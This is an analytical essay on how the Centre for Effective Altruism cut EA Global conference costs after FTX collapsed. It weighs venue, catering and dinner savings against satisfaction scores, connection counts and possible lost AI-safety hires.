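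Real choices would give better evidence than hypothetical ones. Before the next conference, a funder could offer each of 50 organisations a choice of two places or a grant, varying the grant from $1,000 to $50,000, and then carry out a few of the choices at random. An organisation that would give up $50,000 for two places must expect a great deal from them. The offer would measure only what the organisation expects to gain, so the evaluator would still have to check afterwards whether it hired anyone.

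## Deciding what to cut: the 2023 reductions and their results

In 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had to run EA Global with less money, and it had little besides connection counts and satisfaction scores to guide the cuts. Its most expensive conference, in San Francisco in 2022, had cost $3.6 million, or about $2,500 per attendee. The results below cover attendees from every cause, not only AI safety.

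### From San Francisco to the August 2023 plan

CEA held three EA Global conferences in 2022, each with about 1,300 to 1,500 people. *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023* reports an average likelihood to recommend (LTR) of 9.02 and over 36,000 new connections. It attributes those connections to the roughly 1,200 people who answered the survey, which would mean about 30 connections each. CEA more likely scaled the survey answers up to all attendees, which would give a normal average of eight or nine.

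In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. CEA then warned that it would probably spend less on events. It expected to give fewer travel grants, stop serving three meals a day and perhaps go back to unpaid volunteers after trying paid ones at the previous two conferences. It also said it might have to limit places at some events instead of accepting everyone above a certain standard, as it had before.

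Commenters pointed out that cutting travel grants would hurt more if CEA kept admitting people late. Several Australians had applied about 90 days before a 2022 conference and heard back only 30 to 40 days before it. Another commenter found flights from London to San Francisco for £400 to £500 two months ahead, compared with £1,500 or more at short notice. CEA replied that one application would cover all the 2023 conferences, so people could book travel as soon as they were accepted.

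The savings took time because CEA had booked the Bay Area and London venues for 2023 before FTX collapsed. The Bay Area conference cost $2 million and the London one cost £2 million. CEA booked the Boston venue after the collapse. It considered whether that conference still made sense and decided to go ahead, though the manager of EA Global later regretted not thinking harder about it.

CEA set out its full plan in August 2023, in *How much do EAGs cost and why*. It aimed to spend no more than $2 million on any conference, and thought it could keep a significant proportion of the value at about 75 per cent of the cost. It planned to serve about three meals instead of five or six, record fewer talks and choose cheaper venues, even if they had fewer rooms or were harder to reach. It was also considering holding two conferences a year instead of three.

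The price of a default ticket would rise from $200 to perhaps $500. The manager hoped that the cost per attendee would fall from $1,500 to $1,000, which would reduce what donors paid towards each default ticket from $1,300 to $500. The manager acknowledged that attendees would be paying more for a slightly worse conference.

### Why CEA made the cuts

The main reason for the cuts was a shortage of money. Besides the loss of FTX funding, a fall in the stock market had reduced what Open Philanthropy could give. CEA also said that the movement had grown, so grantmakers had more projects to choose from, which it considered a good thing. If the alternatives have improved, a conference can deserve less funding even if it is as useful as before.

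Some people in the movement were also uncomfortable with the spending. One attendee at the 2022 San Francisco conference complained of endless wine, staff who walked around collecting empty cups, and piles of leftover sweaters, and worried about the movement's image and values as well as the waste. CEA wrote the August 2023 post partly because people had asked about costs, and said its staff cared about costs too. But it attributed the cuts to the new funding situation.

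CEA also got some evidence that dinners mattered little, but only after it had decided to cut them. The 2023 Bay Area conference served no dinner on Saturday or Sunday. Attendees reported about as many connections and booked about as many meetings as at conferences with dinner, and the manager thought the event was a bit worse but not massively so. These results gave CEA a reason to keep the cut.

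CEA could not check how the cuts affected careers because it still had no measure of impact-weighted career changes per dollar. The manager also did not know how EA Global compared with 80,000 Hours on that basis.

### What CEA saved

CEA later published some of the savings from its 2024 events:

| Change | Saving or extra income |
|---|---|
| Cheaper venue and catering in London ($1.7 million in 2023, $800,000 in 2024) | $900,000 |
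| Less food and drink in Boston, at the same venue | Over $260,000 |
| One stage fewer in Boston | About $55,000 |
| 45 per cent discount on the venue for EAGxNordics | About $93,000 |
| Production work done by CEA's own staff | Not published |
| Higher contributions from EA Global attendees ($282,000 in 2023, $675,000 in 2024) | $393,000 |

CEA also spent less on filming, signs, security, speaker receptions and trips to inspect venues abroad.

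EA Global's total cost fell from roughly $6 million in 2023 to $4.2 million in 2024. Savings on venue and catering in London account for about half of that fall. Cutting the stage in Boston, a more visible loss to attendees, accounts for about 3 per cent.

Once a conference's catering bill reaches the venue's minimum spend, cutting more meals saves money only if the venue agrees to lower that minimum. Three meals a day throughout the 2023 Boston conference would have cost about $1 million, and CEA reduced this to $550,000 by serving three meals in total. Dropping another meal would have saved at most $10,000, because CEA was already close to the venue's minimum. In 2024, CEA saved a further $260,000 by cutting snacks and weekend dinners and by negotiating with the venue.

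Some cuts may have drawbacks that don't appear in the budget. Recording one stage cost about $50,000, and few people watched the videos. But two commenters said that recordings let them meet people during talks and watch the talks later at home. If CEA records fewer talks, such people may have fewer meetings. The manager had considered this and still thought the cut worthwhile.

Organisers of smaller conferences found savings too. Hutton reports that the Australasian organisers bought three basic laptops for about the cost of hiring display devices for one weekend, and expect to use them for several years. They also deliberately ran fewer sessions because they thought a few good ones were better than many poorly attended ones. When the survey asked which sessions were particularly good, at least one respondent named almost every talk and workshop.

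### Costs and scores after the cuts

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | London 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross cost per attendee | About $2,500 (San Francisco) | About $2,000 | About $1,600 | Not published |
| Net cost per attendee | Not published | About $1,900 | About $1,300 | About $850 |
| Average LTR | 9.02 | 8.70 | About 8.8 | 9.07 |
| New connections per attendee | 8 to 9 | 9.7 | 9.4 | Not published |

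CEA met its target easily, since every EA Global in 2024 cost less than $1.5 million. CEA argues that the cuts did little harm. The average LTR rose slightly between 2023 and 2024, and the average number of connections fell slightly but was still the second highest on record. Only a couple of Boston survey respondents said there were too few talks and workshops. One longtime attendee commented that the conferences were as useful as ever.

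Net cost per attendee fell by $600 between 2023 and 2024. Lower spending accounted for $400 of this, and attendees paying more accounted for the other $200. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real fall in spending was somewhat larger.

The fall from $1,300 to $850 per attendee overstates the drop in cost, because the first figure is an average of three conferences and the second is for London alone. London was already the cheapest of the three in 2024, when its cost per attendee was its lowest since 2019. The Bay Area conference on global catastrophic risks, the closest of the three to AI safety, cost about $1,900 per attendee that year.

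Growth probably did more than cuts to lower the cost per attendee in 2025. Li and colleagues report that all three conferences that year had higher average satisfaction and lower costs per attendee than in 2024. The number of different people attending rose 28 per cent. If EA Global's costs rose 3 per cent, as costs did across its group of programmes, the cost per person fell about 20 per cent (1.03 / 1.28 = 0.80).

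CEA also got better at predicting who would use its travel grants. According to *A reflection on EA Global London*, attendees had previously used only 70 to 75 per cent of the travel support that CEA approved, but they used about 98 per cent in London in 2025. CEA keeps the money when a grant goes unused, but it may already have turned down someone else because it expected to need that money.

CEA doesn't appear to have published costs or scores for the 2026 conferences. *RobertHarling's Quick takes* (Harling, 2024), a running series of short posts, lists their venues as the Hilton Union Square in San Francisco, the InterContinental at the O2 in London and the Sheraton Times Square in New York. CEA also used the London hotel in 2024 and 2025, so London would give the fairest comparison of costs over time.

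The regional conferences show a similar pattern. The average net cost of an in-person EAGx event fell from about $845 per attendee in 2023 to $580 in 2024. The average LTR in 2024 was 8.9, about the same as in the two previous years. *EAGxAmsterdam 2025 what we learned* reports an average LTR of 8.86 for that event.

### Two tests for a cut

CEA's aim of keeping much of the value at 75 per cent of the cost can mean two things, one of which is that the conference produces more value per dollar. If a cut keeps a share v of the value and a share c of the cost, value per dollar changes by a factor of v / c. At 75 per cent of the cost, value per dollar rises only if the conference keeps more than 75 per cent of its value.

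But a cut can pass that test and still be a mistake, because the conference also produces less in total. If its original value is V and its original cost is C, each dollar saved loses

V(1 − v) / C(1 − c)

in value. The cut is worth making only if a dollar does more good than this elsewhere.

Suppose a conference costs $2 million and produces benefits worth $6 million. CEA cuts the cost to $1.5 million and keeps 80 per cent of the benefits, or $4.8 million. The average return rises from $3 to $3.20 per dollar. But CEA has given up $1.2 million of benefits to save $500,000, which is $2.40 for each dollar saved. Whether that was wise depends on the alternatives:

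- If the money would produce less than $2.40 per dollar elsewhere, CEA should keep the original conference.
- If it would produce between $2.40 and $3.20, CEA should make the cut.
- If it would produce more than $3.20, CEA should cancel the conference and spend all the money elsewhere.

The 2024 cuts pass both tests if connections measure value. EA Global kept about 97 per cent of its connections per attendee at 80 per cent of the gross cost. It lost about 0.3 connections for every $400 saved, or one for every $1,300. EAGx events produced a connection for about $65 that year, so the same money could have produced twenty times as many there. The cuts would still look good even if connections at EA Global were five times as useful. This conclusion assumes that the cuts did no harm beyond the small fall in the connection count.

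People discussing the first spending update disagreed about what the money would do elsewhere. One commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had enough money to fund work on the long-term future at current rates for at least a decade, and argued that CEA should therefore compare a dinner with the best grants of the coming years, not just those that fit that year's budget. Another replied that a funder who can support good projects steadily for ten years is far more valuable than one who spends everything at once and disappears. Both can be right, since money saved on dinner can fund a better project five years later. Nobody in the discussion estimated how much good that project would do.

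### Was dinner worth the money?

The commenter who raised Open Philanthropy's reserves also guessed that serving dinner added roughly as much value as making the conference 20 minutes longer, since people could keep talking instead of finding a restaurant. At $30 per head, that is $90 for an extra hour. They first put the cost of the whole conference at $4,000 per head for 20 hours of useful time, or $200 an hour, then corrected it to about $2,000, or $100 an hour. Dinner still looked like slightly better value than the whole conference.

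Dinner at the Oakland Marriott, where CEA held the 2023 Bay Area conference, averaged about $80 a head. At that price, an extra hour would cost $240, more than twice as much as an hour of the conference. Dinner would have to add 48 minutes per person to match the conference's average cost per hour. If attendees would otherwise spend $25 on a meal, dinner's net cost to CEA and attendees together is $55 a head, and 33 minutes would be enough.

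Dinner may well add more than 33 minutes. A member of CEA's events team said that most people at the 2023 Bay Area conference left at about 6 p.m. and didn't come back, whereas when CEA served dinner, many stayed until closing time at 10 p.m. If dinner kept a quarter of attendees there for those four hours, it would add an average of one hour per attendee. The staff member said that cutting dinner reduced the time for networking, but still thought the saving was worth it.

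It is odd, then, that the number of connections didn't fall. People may have gone to restaurants with others from the conference, or they may have spent the late hours at earlier conferences with existing friends. Or the survey may be too crude to show the difference. If Henrike and Tom had been due to meet at 7 p.m. on Saturday and both had gone home at 6, Henrike might have reported eight connections instead of nine, a change too small for anyone to notice even though she would have lost the contact that led to her job.

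CEA could test this by serving dinner only on Saturday at one conference and only on Sunday at the next. The app's records would show how many meetings people had each evening, and the follow-up survey could ask when attendees met their most useful contacts. CEA could also offer dinner as an $80 extra. If hardly anyone bought it, that would suggest attendees don't think it's worth the cost, though they might ignore the benefit to the people they would have talked to.

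### Why before-and-after comparisons are weak

CEA had already begun cutting costs in 2023, so its comparison of 2024 with 2023 starts too late. The average LTR fell from 9.02 in 2022 to 8.70 in 2023, which was more than it rose in 2024. If the early cuts caused that fall, the small rise in 2024 shows only that the later cuts didn't make things worse. But connections rose in 2023, from eight or nine per attendee to 9.7. *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* shows the same conflict at the 2023 conference without weekend dinners, which had a below-average LTR of 8.54 but 11.5 connections per attendee. An evaluator could cite the connections to argue that dropping dinner had helped the conference, or the LTR to argue that it had harmed it.

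Several other things changed at the same time. CEA moved the London conference to a different venue in 2024. The Bay Area conference had a new focus that many attendees liked, which may have raised scores enough to hide some of the harm from the cuts. Attendees may also have expected less after FTX collapsed, and those who had disliked the wine and sweaters may have given a plainer event higher scores.

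Higher ticket prices can raise a conference's average score just by changing who attends. Suppose 100 people would give a conference an average of 8.7, and ten of them would give it 7. If those ten stay home because a ticket costs $500, the average rises to 8.9, even though the other 90 give the same scores as before. That increase is larger than EA Global's in 2024.

Some people who stay away may be those other attendees most need to meet. An experienced attendee wrote that they got little out of EA Global professionally and went mainly to help others, through several hours of one-to-one meetings a day. They thought small inconveniences could put off many people like them, especially a location they had no other reason to visit. CEA had similar worries about moving the conferences to cheaper cities, and it didn't want higher prices to deter senior people. The satisfaction survey goes only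 to people who came, so it can't show whether CEA avoided deterring them.

A fairer comparison would follow the same people. CEA could record which 2022 attendees came back in 2023 and 2024, and compare their scores across those years. It should do this separately for employers and job-seekers in AI safety. If the employers stopped coming, job-seekers could have just as many conversations but a much lower chance of finding a job.

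### Losing a few hires

Average scores are least useful if most of a conference's value comes from a few people. Cutting $400 per attendance saves about $1.15 million a year at 2,870 attendances. That saving outweighs the loss of up to 11 hires that wouldn't otherwise have happened if each is worth $100,000, but only one if each is worth $1 million.

A loss of that size would not show up in LTR. Suppose ten people missed out on jobs because of the cuts, and each gave the conference 5 instead of 10. The average across all attendances would fall by less than 0.02. It might not fall at all, because people who never meet a future employer don't know what they have missed.

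Even a complete count of hires might not show whether the cuts had an effect. If EA Global led to 50 hires one year and 39 the next, chance could easily explain the difference. CEA would need several years of data, or cuts large enough to have a much bigger effect. Until then, it makes sense to start with savings that are unlikely to affect who meets whom, such as cheaper signs or a better price for the same rooms. Cuts that shorten the day or keep employers away are riskier, even if they save as much.

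### Smaller and plainer events

Several commenters on the August 2023 post thought CEA should already have been trying other kinds of events. One suggested taking a year or two off from EA Global to experiment. CEA replied that it was experimenting, with retreats, the Summit on Existential Security and EAGx events in new regions. It had also looked into making EA Global smaller, but didn't think this would reduce the cost per person enough.

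Part of the disagreement is about how connections grow with attendance. One commenter argued that the total grows with the square of attendance, because everyone has more people to meet. If so, one conference of 1,500 would produce three times as many connections as three conferences of 500. Another replied that a day has only so many half-hour slots, so doubling attendance lets people choose their meetings more carefully but doesn't double how many they have. The published averages support the second view, since attendees report about ten connections each at conferences of very different sizes.

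A large conference can still produce better matches. Someone looking for a job in a narrow area of AI safety may find one suitable employer among 500 people and three among 1,500. The manager of EA Global similarly preferred large events because everyone you want to meet goes to the same one. Large events also take less staff time, but the manager wasn't confident about whether three smaller conferences would cost less in total.

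EAGx events are the best evidence for the critics. They cost less than half as much per attendee as EA Global in 2024, after subtracting income, and had similar LTRs and numbers of connections. But a smaller event isn't always better value. The Centre for Effective Altruism found that the even smaller retreats it funded in 2022 cost more per connection than EAGx events. Small events also need cheap venues, since high rent made connections expensive at EAGxNYC despite its LTR of 8.94.

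Another commenter proposed moving many of the AI safety attendees to large, separate conferences, partly funded by the AI industry. Someone replied that separate conferences made sense but objected to industry funding because of the conflict of interest. Separate conferences would at least make it easier to measure results for AI safety, since evaluators would no longer have to distinguish those attendees from everyone else. By 2025, CEA had a programme lead for AI events, Ollie Rodriguez.

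Other critics wanted events to be plainer as well as smaller. One had experience of science-fiction conventions that charge $60 to $120, rely on volunteers and roughly break even. Another had friends who paid about €60,000, or €50 per person, to rent a central venue in Germany for a weekend for over 1,200 people, and could bring in food from nearby restaurants. Venue and catering at EA Global in London in 2023 cost about £850 per person. Catering, which the German price didn't include, was about £490 of this and accounts for most of the gap. But the London venue alone cost about £355 per person, roughly eight times the German price.

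CEA's manager had found that non-profit conferences often charge about $400, usually with less food and fewer meeting rooms. The manager also worried that a company or university that doesn't normally hire out its buildings might handle catering badly or close early without warning. One person who attended EA Global on a Google campus in 2015 had a much worse time than at many later conferences. Sessions could be a five-to-ten-minute walk away, often nobody else turned up, and the attendee eventually stopped trying.

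Another attendee has much happier memories of 2015. In a comment on EA Global's anniversary post, they describe that year's Melbourne conference, which served carrot sticks, corn chips and hummus. They arrived knowing nobody, and the conference photograph includes many people they later worked with. The story shows that a very plain event can matter a lot to someone's career. But people who got nothing out of Melbourne are unlikely to comment on an anniversary post ten years later.

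The cuts support the critics' view that CEA should have acted sooner. It halved its spending on the London venue and catering in a year, with no clear drop in the scores it tracks. Prices in 2022 may have been harder to negotiate, but CEA could probably have saved hundreds of thousands of dollars then too. In its defence, donors had much more money before FTX collapsed, so paying for small improvements made more sense. But donors could have saved that money for 2023, when good projects were short of funding.
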